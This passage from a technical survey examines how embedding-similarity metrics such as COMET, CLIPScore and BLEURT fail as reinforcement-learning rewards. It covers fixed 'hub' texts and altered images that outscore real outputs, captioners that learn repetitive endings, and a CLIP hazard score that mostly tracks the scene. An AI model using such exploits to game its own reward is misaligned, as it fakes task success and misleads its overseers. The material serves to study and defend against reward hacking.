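In *Hacking Neural Evaluation Metrics with Single Hub Text*, Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2025) found texts that do outscore a working system. For each language pair, they fitted one text to the 2023 test set of WMT, an annual translation competition, and scored it on the 997 sentences of the 2024 set. For comparison, M2M100, a multilingual model with 418 million parameters, translated every sentence individually. The table gives COMET scores, multiplied by 100, and chrF scores, which measure overlap in short character sequences.

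| Output | English–Japanese COMET | chrF | English–German COMET | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2M100's translations | 71.4 | 21.4 | 66.0 | 46.6 |
| One fixed text | 79.1 | 2.7 | 67.8 | 12.6 |
| One fixed text, fluent | 61.3 | 4.2 | 46.6 | 16.3 |
| One vector, with no text required | 91.1 | – | 97.1 | – |

The text in the second row is not natural language, and by chrF it shares almost nothing with the references. Its COMET scores also varied less than M2M100's. For English–Japanese, they ranged from 42.5 to 91.7, while M2M100's ranged from 14.7 to 99.7. The fixed text therefore scored at least 27.8 points higher on the sentence that M2M100 translated worst. A policy would gain most from such a text on the prompts it handles worst.

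M2M100 is a fairly weak baseline. On the 2023 English–Japanese set, the fixed text scored 83.1, higher than six of the 16 competing systems but below the best system's 88.2. Even that rank is inflated, because Deguchi and colleagues had fitted the text to this set. In three other translation directions, the same text scored between 60.7 and 63.4, below M2M100 each time.

The last row of the table shows the score a policy could reach if it could output any vector. Requiring a real string of tokens lowered the score by 12 points for English–Japanese and 29 for English–German, and requiring fluent text lowered it by another 18 and 21. These constraints therefore reduce much of the danger. The true drops may be smaller, because nobody can check every possible text and higher-scoring ones may exist.

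Ordinary mismatched text scores far lower than the fixed text. In *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) replaced the reference for each of 6,902 good translations with the reference for a different sentence. The average COMET score fell from 88.2 to 44.6. It fell to 55.8 for English–Japanese and 38.3 for English–German. The fixed text scored 23 and 30 points above these two scores, while the fluent text scored only about 6 and 8 points above them. The comparison is rough because the test sentences differ, but it suggests that most of the fluent text's score is what COMET gives to any unrelated sentence.

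Gain and colleagues had left the correct source sentence in place, which could have inflated the scores. The effect was probably small, because swapping the source instead of the reference lowered the COMET score by only 4.2 points. XCOMET-XXL, a larger relative of COMET, lost 41 points when they swapped the source and 61 when they swapped the reference. To score well on it, a fixed text would have to overcome strong sensitivity to both the source and the reference, rather than to the reference alone. Deguchi and colleagues tested only one COMET model, so it is unknown whether a single text could do as well on XCOMET.

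### One caption for thousands of photographs

The same team studied CLIPScore in *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP* (Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai, 2026). For each of ten encoders, they fitted one text using 5,000 MSCOCO photographs, then tested it on 5,000 others and on nocaps, a set of 4,500 images that differ from MSCOCO's. The first three encoders in the table come from OpenAI, and the rest are similar models from other organisations.

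| Encoder | MSCOCO, human captions | MSCOCO, fixed text | nocaps, human captions | nocaps, fixed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP B/32 | 0.759 | 0.842 | 0.758 | 0.814 |
| CLIP L/14 | 0.639 | 0.649 | 0.623 | 0.622 |
| CLIP L/14-336 | 0.654 | 0.701 | 0.631 | 0.663 |
| LAION L/14 | 0.748 | 0.782 | 0.740 | 0.729 |
| LAION H/14 | 0.771 | 0.825 | 0.759 | 0.716 |
| LAION g/14 | 0.721 | 0.747 | 0.714 | 0.680 |
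| DFN2B L/14 | 0.722 | 0.814 | 0.712 | 0.737 |
| DFN5B H/14 | 0.838 | 0.974 | 0.837 | 0.841 |
| DFN5B H/14-378 | 0.837 | 1.023 | 0.841 | 0.814 |
| AltCLIP | 0.635 | 0.643 | 0.623 | 0.628 |

On MSCOCO, the fixed text beat the human captions with all ten encoders. On nocaps, it won with five, and the human captions won with the other five by 0.001 to 0.043. Some of the text's advantage therefore comes from fitting MSCOCO's mix of images. The clearest example is DFN5B H/14-378, where the text outscored the human caption for 90% of MSCOCO images but only 41% of nocaps images.

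Deguchi and colleagues point out that this encoder's scores agree well with human judgements of captions, so such agreement does not protect against a text of this kind. Xu, Lu and colleagues argue more generally, in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, that correlation with human ratings is no longer enough once someone optimises against the metric.

SigLIP 2, a newer encoder with a different training loss, was also vulnerable. The fixed text scored 0.406 on MSCOCO and 0.400 on nocaps, compared with 0.381 and 0.380 for human captions.

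Deguchi and colleagues then added the text to a collection of captions and searched the collection with photographs. For CLIP B/32, a single copy lowered the share of MSCOCO photographs with a correct caption as the top result from 50.5% to 44.2%, while a randomly chosen caption left it at 50.5%. For DFN5B H/14-378, a single copy of the text lowered the share from 70.4% to 41.1%. Adding a thousand copies of the text cut the share of correct captions found among the first 1,000 results from 99.0% to 52.2%. With a thousand copies of a random caption, that share was 98.6%.

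With CLIP B/32, the text outscored the human caption for 78.6% of photographs but lowered search accuracy by only 6.3 points, because ranking first in a search requires outscoring every caption in the collection, including all five written for that photograph. GRPO training resembles the easier comparison with a single caption, since each output is compared only with others in its group.

### Images built to match every query

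Images can become hubs more easily than texts, because small changes to the pixels move an image's embedding smoothly. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) slightly altered an ordinary image to bring it close to 100 sample captions, then added it to a gallery of 5,000 MSCOCO images. With the encoder ImageBind, one such image was the top result for 21,136 of 25,000 caption queries, compared with 102 for the largest natural hub in the gallery. Averaged over 100 altered images, the share of queries with the right image on top fell from 48.4% to 10.9%. The share with the right image in the top ten fell only from 81.0% to 79.8%, because the altered image takes up only one place.

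ImageBind's average cosines explain why this works.

| Pair | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| An image and unrelated captions | 0.014 |
| Two captions | 0.219 |
| An image and its own caption | 0.311 |
| The built image and all captions | 0.392 |
| The average caption embedding and all captions | 0.454 |

The captions do not cluster very tightly. Their average cosine is 0.219, lower than BGE-large's for random texts. But a correct image-caption match reaches only 0.311, so an image reasonably close to the average caption scores higher than the correct one. A generic output can win with a much weaker shared direction when a score compares images with text than when it compares texts with each other.

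Zhang, Suya and colleagues found that the image was the top result for 85.1% of queries when they aimed it at the average, but for only 11.8% when they aimed it at the single most central caption. When the queries were images, the built image came first for only 4% to 20% of them, depending on the encoder. The researchers think this is because images and texts form separate clusters, so a similarity high enough to rank first when matching an image to a text may be too low when matching it to another image.

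A standard hubness correction, which lowers the scores of images that match too many typical queries, removed the built image from the top position. It did much less against hubs aimed at a single concept. Zhang, Suya and colleagues divided the captions into 1,000 clusters of related meaning and built images for individual clusters. These images were the top result for every caption in their cluster before the correction and for 95.3% after it. The correction had little effect because few of the typical queries resemble the targeted ones. Similarity rewards usually cover a single kind of task, so single-topic hubs are probably more relevant to training.

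An image built as a hub on three encoders ranked first for about 76% of queries on a fourth encoder that closely resembled one of the three, but for at most 0.2% on dissimilar encoders. A second encoder of a different design would therefore probably expose a hub that was not built to work on both.

### Geometry or a badly trained output layer

CLIPScore and ImageBind both use plain cosine similarity, so a fixed output scores best when its embedding points in the mean direction of the embeddings it is compared with. For a text to get there, the encoder also has to misplace it, because captions normally stay in their own cluster, well away from the images. Deguchi and colleagues found such a text, a meaningless string unlike anything the encoder normally sees. When they plotted the embeddings along their three main directions, it lay outside the caption cluster, near the centre of the images.

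COMET's weakness looks more like a fault in its output network. The free vector scored 97.1 for English–German, whereas the good translations in Gain and colleagues' data averaged 78.2 with their correct references. If COMET rewarded closeness alone, one vector would have to lie closer to hundreds of different references than good translations lie to their own, which is unlikely when the translations and references are sentences in the same language. More likely, the network gives high ratings to combinations of vectors that its training data never covered. Scoring the plain average of the reference embeddings would test this, because a high score would suggest a geometric cause instead.

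Some metrics that don't compare separate embeddings also have universal outputs. One of the hotel sentences that Yan and colleagues found scored between 0.83 and 0.90 on BLEURT against three unrelated references, one of which was a single letter. They attribute this to the training data, since their translation data contained many hotel reviews and they suspect that similar data had also shaped BLEURT. They found another case in BARTScore, which rates a text by the probability a language model assigns to it. After training on BARTScore, a German–English system often just repeated one place name.

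The cause affects which repair can work. Subtracting the average embedding may help a cosine score, but it cannot fix an output network that scores unfamiliar vectors incorrectly.

### What a policy could find in training

A policy would almost never sample the strings that did best on COMET and CLIPScore. Suppose a string has 20 unrelated tokens, each with a probability of one in 100,000. The starting policy would write it once in $10^{100}$ attempts. If an ordinary translation has a probability of $10^{-10}$, it is $10^{90}$ times more likely than the string. The fixed English–Japanese text scored 0.077 more than M2M100's translations on COMET's original scale, so by the formula for the KL penalty, the ideal policy prefers the string only if

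$$\beta<\frac{0.077}{\ln 10^{90}}\approx0.0004$$

Some projects, including Plashchinsky's, use weaker penalties than this. But even with no penalty, training cannot reinforce a string the policy never produces. The policy would have to reach it through intermediate texts that each score a little better than the last, and nobody has shown that such a path exists for a translation model.

Fluent text is easier to sample, but the fluent fixed texts scored 10 and 19 points below M2M100. A policy that translates as well as M2M100 would therefore lose reward by switching to one of them. A much weaker policy might gain, especially on its hardest prompts.

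The BLEURT collapse shows that training can find a universal output without a deliberate search when the policy already tends to produce similar text. Yan and colleagues' method compared 12 candidate translations to which the model assigned high probability. Hotel reviews were common in the model's training data, so similar sentences could appear among the candidates, and BLEURT then rewarded them. BLEURT training collapsed for translation from English into German and Chinese but stayed stable for all three directions into English.

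Training on COMET has gone wrong in milder ways. When Yan and colleagues trained an English–German system on an earlier COMET model, its COMET score rose by 13.4% and its BLEU score fell by 14.8%, but the system did not converge on a fixed output. Some of the fall in BLEU may be harmless, since a good paraphrase can use different words from the reference. *Translation with Thought* (2026) describes a more harmful case, in which the reward came only from COMET and a related metric that needs no reference. The reward stayed high while BLEU fell quickly, and the model drifted towards vague paraphrases and words copied from the source. Adding BLEU to the reward fixed the problem. *Mending the Holes* (2026) instead adds checks on the output's language and its word alignment with the source.

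A policy may also keep its real answer and add something that the metric ignores. Yan and colleagues trained a system with a version of BARTScore that measures how well the output predicts the reference, and the system learned endings that it could attach to a correct translation without lowering the score. A check for identical outputs would miss this, because each translation is still different.

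## Image–text similarity as a reward

A frozen image–text encoder such as CLIP can score any picture against any sentence, so it can supply a reward for tasks that are easy to describe but hard to program. The picture might be a camera view of a simulated robot, a game screen, or a photograph for a captioning model to describe. The geometry of the shared embedding space complicates these rewards, because images and texts occupy separate regions and descriptions of good and bad outcomes in the same scene often have nearly the same embedding.

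### Robots, games and driving

*Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, by Rocamonde and colleagues, uses CLIP's cosine similarity between a rendered scene and a written goal as the reward. The goals were as short as "a humanoid robot kneeling". The simulated humanoid learned five of eight poses with a 100% success rate. It put its hands on its hips in 64% of trials, but never crossed its arms or stood on one leg.

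Success depended on how the scene looked. With the simulator's original colours, the humanoid knelt in 36% of trials. More realistic textures raised this to 91%, and a better camera position then raised it to 100%. Encoder size also mattered, since the humanoid learned to kneel only with the largest of four CLIP models.

Rocamonde and colleagues also had to remove the rules that end an episode early. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, an episode normally ends when the pole falls, so any positive reward per step would teach the agent to keep the pole up, even if CLIP could not recognise an upright pole.

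At Google DeepMind, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, turned the cosines into a yes-or-no reward. For an image embedding $x$ and a goal embedding $t_l$, they compared the goal with a fixed set of alternatives:

$$p_l=\frac{e^{x\cdot t_l/\tau}}{\sum_{l'}e^{x\cdot t_{l'}/\tau}}$$

The agent earns 1 if $p_l$ exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. The parameter $\tau$ controls how sharply the formula favours the best match. Any component shared by all the goal embeddings multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by the same factor, so it cancels. But a goal that lies closer than the others to images in general still gets a higher probability for every image.

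The agents learned to find and lift objects in a simulated home and to open apps on a simulated phone. True success rose with the reward, and no reward hacking was observed within the training budget. Larger encoders, up to 1.4 billion parameters, gave more accurate rewards.

Other results are less encouraging. *RL-VLM-F* (2024) reports that RoboCLIP, a similarity reward, performed poorly on three robot tasks when the goal was a text description instead of a video demonstration. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) describes a 2024 comparison of several ways to generate rewards, including embedding similarity, in which reward models trained on an AI model's preferences worked best.

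### Why images and texts lie apart

CLIP's image and text embeddings form two separate clusters. The difference between the average image embedding $\bar x$ and the average text embedding $\bar t$ is the modality gap:

$$\Delta=\bar x-\bar t$$

Liang and colleagues described the gap in 2022 and traced it to the start of training. An untrained network maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, so two encoders with different random weights begin with different cones.

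Training pulls matching pairs together but puts little pressure on the image and text clusters to merge. Suppose every image embedding contains a fixed vector $p$, every text embedding contains a fixed vector $q$, and both are at right angles to the directions in which individual items differ. Each image–text cosine then includes the same constant $p\cdot q$, which has no effect on the usual contrastive loss.

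In real embeddings, some captions lie further than others along the direction of the gap between the image and text clusters, and so do some images. Moving the clusters together therefore changes which pairs score highest. Without this variation, the gap would lower all the cosines and leave their order unchanged.

### Closing the gap can create hubs

In September 2026, Sato, Kiyama and colleagues, in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026), showed that closing the gap can make a classifier choose a few classes far too often. They studied zero-shot classification, in which CLIP assigns a picture to the class whose caption, such as "a photo of a cat", has the highest cosine with it. The simplest way to close the gap is to shift the images by $-\alpha\Delta$ and the texts by $+\alpha\Delta$. At $\alpha=0.5$ the two averages coincide. Before rescaling to length one, the new score of image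 $x$ with class caption $t_c$ is

$$(x-\alpha\Delta)\cdot(t_c+\alpha\Delta)=x\cdot t_c+\alpha\,x\cdot\Delta-\alpha\,\Delta\cdot t_c-\alpha^2\|\Delta\|^2$$

For a given image, only the first and third terms differ between classes. The third, $-\alpha\,\Delta\cdot t_c$, does not depend on the image, so it gives some classes an advantage on every image. Suppose the correct class has a cosine of 0.30 and a wrong one has 0.28, while $\Delta\cdot t_c$ is −0.30 for the correct class and −0.36 for the wrong one. At $\alpha=0.5$, the correct class gains 0.15 and the wrong one gains 0.18, which puts the wrong class ahead.

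Sato and colleagues call the resulting concentration prediction-level hubness. It concerns the labels a classifier chooses, whereas ordinary hubness concerns neighbours in the embedding space. On ten image datasets, small corrections tended to help, but setting $\alpha=0.5$ cut accuracy by 15.1 percentage points on average. In the worst settings, 33,804 previously correct predictions became wrong, and on average five classes per dataset received 67% of these errors.

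Classes with a larger bias term were more likely to become hubs, with an average rank correlation of 0.74 between the term's size and the number of predictions a class received. When Sato and colleagues subtracted the term from the scores, predictions became less concentrated on every dataset, and accuracy partly recovered on most. This is good evidence that the bias causes the concentration. A larger CLIP model still lost 10.5 points. But CLIPRefine, which retrains the encoders, narrowed the gap without concentrating the predictions, so the harm comes from how the gap is closed.

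They limit their claims to zero-shot classification. The formula suggests that the same shift would bias a reward, although nobody appears to have tested this in training. Baumli and colleagues' reward is used to choose among goals much as a classifier chooses among classes, so it would have the same bias. A captioning model that writes several captions for one photograph would get a higher reward for captions whose embeddings lie farther from the images along the gap. For a robot with one fixed goal, the caption's term is constant, and $\alpha\,x\cdot\Delta$ would instead favour camera views whose embeddings lie farther from the texts.

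### Subtracting a plain description of the scene

Goal-baseline regularisation, which Rocamonde and colleagues introduced, leaves the gap in place and reduces its influence. It uses a second, neutral caption of the scene, such as "a humanoid robot", as a baseline. Let $s$, $g$ and $b$ be the unit-length embeddings of the rendered image, the goal and the baseline, and let $L$ be the line through $b$ and $g$. The reward is

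$$R=1-\tfrac12\left\|\alpha\,\text{proj}_L s+(1-\alpha)\,s-g\right\|^2$$

where $\text{proj}_L s$ is the point on the line nearest to $s$. The setting $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1 and has no connection with the $\alpha$ used for closing the gap.

The formula is easier to read after splitting the distance from image to goal into two parts. If $h$ is the image's distance from the line and $a$ is the remaining distance along the line to the goal, then

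$$R=1-\tfrac12a^2-\tfrac12(1-\alpha)^2h^2$$

At $\alpha=0$ this is the ordinary cosine. Raising $\alpha$ reduces the penalty for being off the line, and at $\alpha=1$ only the position along it counts. With $D$ as the distance between the two captions,

$$a=\frac D2-\frac{s\cdot g-s\cdot b}{D}$$

so full regularisation rewards the difference between the image's cosines to the goal and to the baseline, until the image draws level with the goal. This cancels whatever the two captions share.

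For example, if the image has a cosine of 0.30 with the goal and 0.27 with the baseline, and the two captions have a cosine of 0.90 with each other, the squared distance from image to goal is 1.40. Only 0.02 of that lies along the line through the two captions. The other 98% includes the modality gap and everything in the picture unrelated to the goal.

Regularisation brought modest improvements. For kneeling, it made the reward agree better with human labels at all four encoder sizes, and it helped the smaller encoders most. On MountainCar, where a car has to reach the top of a hill, it also made the reward rise more steadily towards the goal, provided the scene had realistic textures.

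The humanoid fully mastered five poses, all without regularisation. On the three less successful poses, regularisation at $\alpha=0.2$ made little difference, and higher values made performance worse. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP cannot distinguish crossed arms from an ordinary standing pose. If so, using regularisation to remove other directions from the embedding would not supply that distinction.

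Independent tests of this regularisation are hard to find. The driving system VLM-RL instead subtracts a caption that describes bad driving rather than a neutral scene. A recent audit tested the assumption that this leaves only what separates safe driving from dangerous driving.

### A safety score that follows the scene

The audit belongs to a series of three 2026 papers by Samuel Tetteh and Cody Fleming. *Seeing Before Colliding* (June) proposed that CLIP could warn a simulated race car of danger before a collision. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (September) found no CLIP signal that rose before a collision. *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (October) examined what the score measures.

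The score uses four captions of safe driving, such as "the racecar is centered on the track and driving safely", and four of danger, such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". If $c_{\text{safe}}$ and $c_{\text{danger}}$ are a frame's average cosines with the two groups, the margin and the confidence are

$$m=c_{\text{safe}}-c_{\text{danger}},\qquad \kappa=\left|\frac{2}{1+e^{-100m}}-1\right|$$

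From the driver's viewpoint, $m$ was positive in 99% of frames, so a lower $\kappa$ nearly always meant a smaller margin.

Tetteh and Fleming applied the score to recordings of policies that had never received it, so it could not have influenced the driving or the collisions. In 180 episodes they found 130 isolated contacts, each after at least 20 steps without one, and compared the frames before contact with contact-free frames from the same episode. Starting about 20 steps before contact, $\kappa$ was 0.16 lower than in the contact-free frames (roughly 0.8 standard deviations). Matching the frames on the position of the nearest hazard, and in some versions on the time to reach it, only reduced the difference to between 0.13 and 0.15.

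The score therefore carries some information about coming contacts. However, it dropped by 1.37 standard deviations when the nearest hazard was far away and by only 0.34, which was not clearly different from zero, when it was near. A hazard detector should react most when a barrier is close. Tetteh and Fleming did not test the difference between the two drops. Their explanation is that a car often drifts out of line before it hits anything, so the view stops resembling the racetrack scene that all the captions describe.

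They then changed the wording and rescored the same frames.

| Captions | Example | Change before contact, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | "centered on the track and driving safely" | −0.53 |
| Danger | "about to crash into the barrier" | −0.23 (unclear) |
| Safe captions, negated | "not centered" and "not driving safely" | −0.51 |
| Absurd claims about the car | "the racecar is made of cheese" | −0.36 (unclear) |
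| Unrelated scenes | "a bowl of fruit on a wooden table" | +0.44 |

"Unclear" means the 95% interval includes zero. Stating the opposite of each safe caption hardly changed the result, whereas describing a different scene reversed it. The two captions that mention a collision without describing the track showed no clear change.

The caption embeddings help explain this. In the system's CLIP model, ViT-B/32, the average cosine between a safe and a danger caption was 0.883, the same as between two safe captions. Two danger captions averaged 0.898. The groups are so close together that the safe and danger scores mostly move together, and both fell before contact.

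Tetteh and Fleming also scored frames against the average of all eight captions, without contrasting safety with danger. Over nine policies, this score fell by 0.42 standard deviations before contact and the margin fell by 0.58, so the drop along the shared direction was 73% as large. That figure compares two separate scores that respond to the same change in the view, and is not a share of the margin. They prove that the margin cancels the shared direction exactly, because it subtracts one group's average from the other's. A contrast can therefore remove the captions' shared direction and still mostly measure how well the picture fits the scene.

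### Evidence that geometry is not the whole story

The division into safe and danger captions contributed to the drop. Of the 70 ways to split the eight captions into two equal groups, the original split produced the third-largest drop. The average drop was only 0.11, and some splits reversed the sign. The margin also outperformed random directions in the embedding space and several measures of how unusual a frame was, but it did not clearly outperform two simple image statistics, pixel variance and edge density.

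The danger score can also rise before contact when the captions are better separated. With a larger encoder, ViT-L/14, the average cosine between safe and danger captions fell to 0.794, and the danger score rose by 0.84 standard deviations on the same frames. Replacing the eight captions with two short labels raised the danger score by 0.39 with the original encoder. Better separation may therefore make these scores more useful, but Tetteh and Fleming did not test whether the larger encoder was responding to the hazards.

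Whether the score drops also depends on the camera, which caption geometry does not explain. When the same race was rendered from four cameras, only the driver's view showed a clear drop. In the navigation task PointGoal1, only the overhead views showed one, and in another task three of the four views did. MetaDrive, the driving simulator used for training, showed no drop in its usual top-down view. A test with taller hazards, which are easier to see from the ground, did not explain the pattern. A designer would have to check the score separately for each camera and environment.

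### When a constant works as well

Tetteh and Fleming also trained policies in MetaDrive's densest traffic to test whether the confidence had to depend on the current frame. One control fixed $\kappa$ at 0.85, and another replayed values from a different episode.

| Confidence during training | Episodes with catastrophic cost |
|---|---|
| No CLIP reward | 28.1% |
| From the current frame | 19.2% |
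| Constant | 17.6% |
| From another episode | 21.0% |

The constant did not do detectably worse than the real confidence (p = 0.71), although the experiment was too small to show that they are equivalent. It reduced catastrophes compared with no CLIP reward (p = 0.036), but the size of that benefit is uncertain. The safety gain is therefore not evidence that the confidence detects hazards.

This control may not have removed all visual information. In the September version of the method, the reward bonus is

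$$0.1\,\kappa\,\frac{1+c_{\text{safe}}}{2}$$

If the October experiment used the same formula, the bonus still depended on $c_{\text{safe}}$ even with $\kappa$ fixed. But cosines of this kind vary so little that the bonus was probably almost constant too. A nearly constant bonus can still change behaviour if a mistake can end the episode early, as in CartPole.

The same constant can make training look successful. With $\kappa=1$ and a cosine of 0.28, the bonus is 0.064 per step, or 64 over a 1,000-step episode. In June, Tetteh and Fleming reported returns of about 64 for several CLIP-trained race cars, compared with 1.6 for a policy trained without CLIP, and credited the CLIP reward. In an October audit, they found that the bonus made up more than 99% of the logged return in nine such runs. Without the bonus, the returns overlapped with those of policies trained without CLIP.

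Numerical precision matters when cosines vary this little. Tetteh and Fleming used 32-bit numbers because 16-bit numbers reduced the similarities to about 17 distinct values. Between 0.25 and 0.5, neighbouring 16-bit numbers are about 0.00024 apart, so 17 of them cover a range of only 0.004. GRPO could magnify these rounding steps like any other noise.

### Captioners trained on CLIP similarity

A captioning policy writes text for a fixed image. In *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2022) trained captioning models on several rewards, including CLIPScore. They measured how specific the captions were by using each one to search for its own image.

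| Reward | CLIPScore | CIDEr | Own photograph ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | 0.759 | 124.9 | 20.9% |
| CLIPScore | 0.860 | 11.2 | 42.5% |
| CLIPScore plus grammar | 0.793 | 71.0 | 35.8% |
| None (human captions) | – | – | 29.5% |

Training with CLIPScore as the reward made captions more specific, which counts against the idea that similarity rewards always push a policy towards generic output. The test used each caption to search for its photograph among 5,000. If all the photographs had shared one caption, the search would have ranked the right photograph first about once. However, the search also used CLIP, so it partly measured the same thing as the reward.

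The captions were also badly written. One for a photograph of an airport ended "outside a terminal window motion position area motionn", and one for a photograph of cyclists ended "motion stance p". Both endings include "motion", which might be part of an ending that raises the score for many photographs, as the hub texts that fool CLIPScore do to a greater degree. Two examples are too few to establish this, but adding such endings to captions of unrelated photographs would test it.

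Cho and colleagues added a grammar reward to fix the problem. They damaged human captions by repeating, removing, inserting, swapping or shuffling words, then trained CLIP's text encoder and a small extra network to recognise the damage. The new reward was twice the CLIPScore plus the estimated probability that the caption was grammatical. This largely removed the repetition, and human raters preferred the resulting captions to those from CIDEr training by 51.0% to 30.8%.

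In *Multimodal Knowledge Alignment with Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Chung and colleagues (2022) expected reward hacking. They kept the language model frozen and trained only a small network that passes it information about the image. They also added a KL penalty, a reward for text with high probability under an ordinary language model, and a penalty for repetition.

In *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model*, Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues (2024) found that, with one common image encoder, captions averaged 1.5 repeated words before reinforcement learning and 11.2 after training with CLIPScore as the reward. When the reward was PAC-Score, a relative of CLIPScore fine-tuned on cleaner captions, the average was 5.1.

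Moratelli and colleagues then retrained CLIP to match photographs with human captions and reject the faulty ones that the CLIPScore and PAC-Score captioners had written. A captioner trained with the retrained CLIP as its reward repeated 2.6 words per caption, and its CIDEr score was 81.4, compared with 1.1 after CLIPScore training. When they used hand-made errors instead, CIDEr reached only 41.2. Errors that a policy has produced are evidently more useful for training the reward than errors a designer thinks of. But a new policy might produce errors that the retrained reward does not penalise, so the process may need repeating.

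### Missing information and misleading geometry

Some of these failures occur because the encoder omits information, such as who is chasing whom in "a dog chases a cat". Correcting the geometry would not restore that information, just as it would not restore collapsed dimensions. Tetteh and Fleming cite a 2023 study by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, which found that models like CLIP treat a sentence much like an unordered collection of words. They also cite a 2025 study by Alhamoud and colleagues, which found such models insensitive to negation.

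Repeated words in captions fit this explanation, because an encoder that largely ignores word order has little basis for penalising a jumbled or repetitive ending. Both successful repairs retrained the encoder, which a purely geometric correction would have left unchanged.

Tetteh and Fleming's safety score seems to suffer from both kinds of failure. The high cosines between safe and danger captions are a geometric problem, and a contrast can in principle remove what the captions share. But scores from the negated captions correlated with scores from the originals at 0.95 on average, so the encoder had captured little of the difference that "not" makes.

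The clearest case of missing information comes from truncated text, not geometry. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) compared real captions with altered ones for the same images, using 22,000 pairs. The alterations lowered the median CLIP cosine only from 0.303 to 0.294. CLIP accepts at most 77 tokens, while these captions averaged 150 words. In 43% of the pairs, the alteration came after the cut-off, so the real and altered captions had identical scores.

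## Correcting the vectors before comparing them

A designer can measure a shared direction and a few dominant ones from the average and variances of a sample of embeddings, then try to remove them. The simplest corrections adjust only the final score, others change the vectors before comparing them, and the most thorough retrain the encoder.

### Thresholds and rescaling

Some designers only rescale or shift the cosine. *Calibration-Reasoning Framework for Descriptive Speech Quality Assessment* (2026) rewards descriptions of audio faults with $(1+\cos)/2$, which maps the range from −1 to 1 onto 0 to 1. This does not remove the baseline similarity between unrelated texts, so an unrelated text with a cosine of 0.70 now scores 0.85. GRPO would cancel the change if similarity were the only reward, but here it is added to an accuracy reward, so halving the scale of the similarity halves its weight.

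The threshold that Zhang, Liu and colleagues apply to their Tibetan rewards does remove a baseline:

$$R=\max\left(0,\ \frac{\cos(e,r)-\tau}{1-\tau}\right)$$

Here $\tau$ is the threshold, and unrelated text whose similarity falls below it no longer gets a high score. Outputs above $\tau$ keep the same order, so a generic output that scored too high still does.

A badly placed threshold can make this worse. In the earlier group of four, the three on-topic answers had cosines of 0.712, 0.748 and 0.784, and the generic output had 0.800. With $\tau=0.79$, only the generic output gets a nonzero reward, and its advantage under GRPO rises from 1.15 to 1.73. With $\tau=0.81$, all four get zero, so the group gives no training signal. The threshold helps only if it is above the generic output's score and the policy can already produce some answers that score above the threshold. Zhang, Liu and colleagues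 compared different combinations of rewards but not different thresholds, so their results don't show how much their threshold contributed.

*Reinforced Curriculum Pre-Alignment for Domain-Adaptive VLMs* (2026) combines the cosine with checks on logical consistency and named entities, then assigns a reward of +1 above a threshold and −1 below it. An output just above the threshold gets the same reward as a perfect one, and a group that falls entirely on one side provides no learning signal. *SemReward-VL* (2026), which trains a model to describe videos for assessing child development, reports a related problem without a threshold. When all 16 descriptions in a group received similar rewards, the rewards gave little guidance for the update, and errors about temporal direction persisted.

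Repetition needs a different remedy. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same kind of rescaling to reward steps in a failed attempt for resembling steps in a successful one. Repeated observations and routine navigation moves would match many steps without making progress, so each step in the successful attempt can earn credit only once, and only in order. The method scores pairs with a network that processes both texts together, but the rule would work equally well with embeddings.

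### Subtracting similarity to the average

Pappone and colleagues subtract a baseline that depends on the output. If $r$ is the embedding of the tutor's explanation and $\bar v$ is the average embedding of a random sample from their data, the reward is

$$R=4\left(\cos(e,r)-\cos(e,\bar v)\right)$$

The factor of 4 brings the reward into a range of roughly 0 to 1, comparable to the three other rewards it is added to. Those are worth one point each, for a correct answer, the required format and visible reasoning.

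Pappone and colleagues began with an Italian version of an eight-billion-parameter reasoning model. They trained it further on textbooks and on questions from Italian medical-school entrance exams, then ran 1,000 steps of GRPO. Three language models then judged pairs of explanations for questions on logic, mathematics and physics. The researchers converted the verdicts into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

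| Model | Average Elo |
|---|---|
| GRPO with similarity minus baseline | 1,554 |
| GRPO with the same reward plus ROUGE-L | 1,542 |
| GRPO with ROUGE-L | 1,507 |
| GRPO with a language-model judge | 1,481 |
| Baseline model | 1,467 |

On the standard Elo scale, a 47-point lead over ROUGE-L means winning about 57% of comparisons, and a 74-point lead over the judge-trained model means winning about 60%. The advantage was in the explanations, because all three rewards led to nearly the same accuracy on the questions (0.581 for similarity and 0.580 for the other two).

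Pappone and colleagues report no run without the subtraction, so the ratings support their similarity reward as a whole but not the subtraction itself. The reward's scale may also explain part of its lead. They adjusted the similarity reward to fill the range from 0 to 1, and acknowledge that rewards with different ranges can have unequal influence on an unweighted sum.

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* reused the formula in 2026 to train a model that summarises a group's opinions even when one participant tries to hijack it with hidden instructions. The baseline is the average of 3,000 statements written without an attack, and the factor is 2. The pipeline also screened out attacks and tallied opinions, so the reported improvement doesn't show how much the subtraction helped either.

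### Why subtraction can reward exaggeration

The earlier example, in which every reference has a cosine of 0.8 with the mean direction $\mu$, shows what the subtraction does. Leaving out the factor of 4, the reward is

$$e\cdot r-e\cdot\mu=e\cdot(r-\mu)$$

This is the ordinary one-reference score, but with a target that lies beyond the reference, farther from the mean. If $r=0.8\,\mu+0.6\,s$, the new target is $-0.2\,\mu+0.6\,s$.

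The correction does remove the advantage of generic outputs. The generic output falls from 0.80 to −0.20, while an on-topic answer with a specific match of 0.4 earns −0.016 and now ranks higher. But an exact copy of the reference earns only $1-0.8=0.20$, and the highest possible reward is the length of the new target:

$$\|r-\mu\|=\sqrt{0.04+0.36}\approx0.63$$

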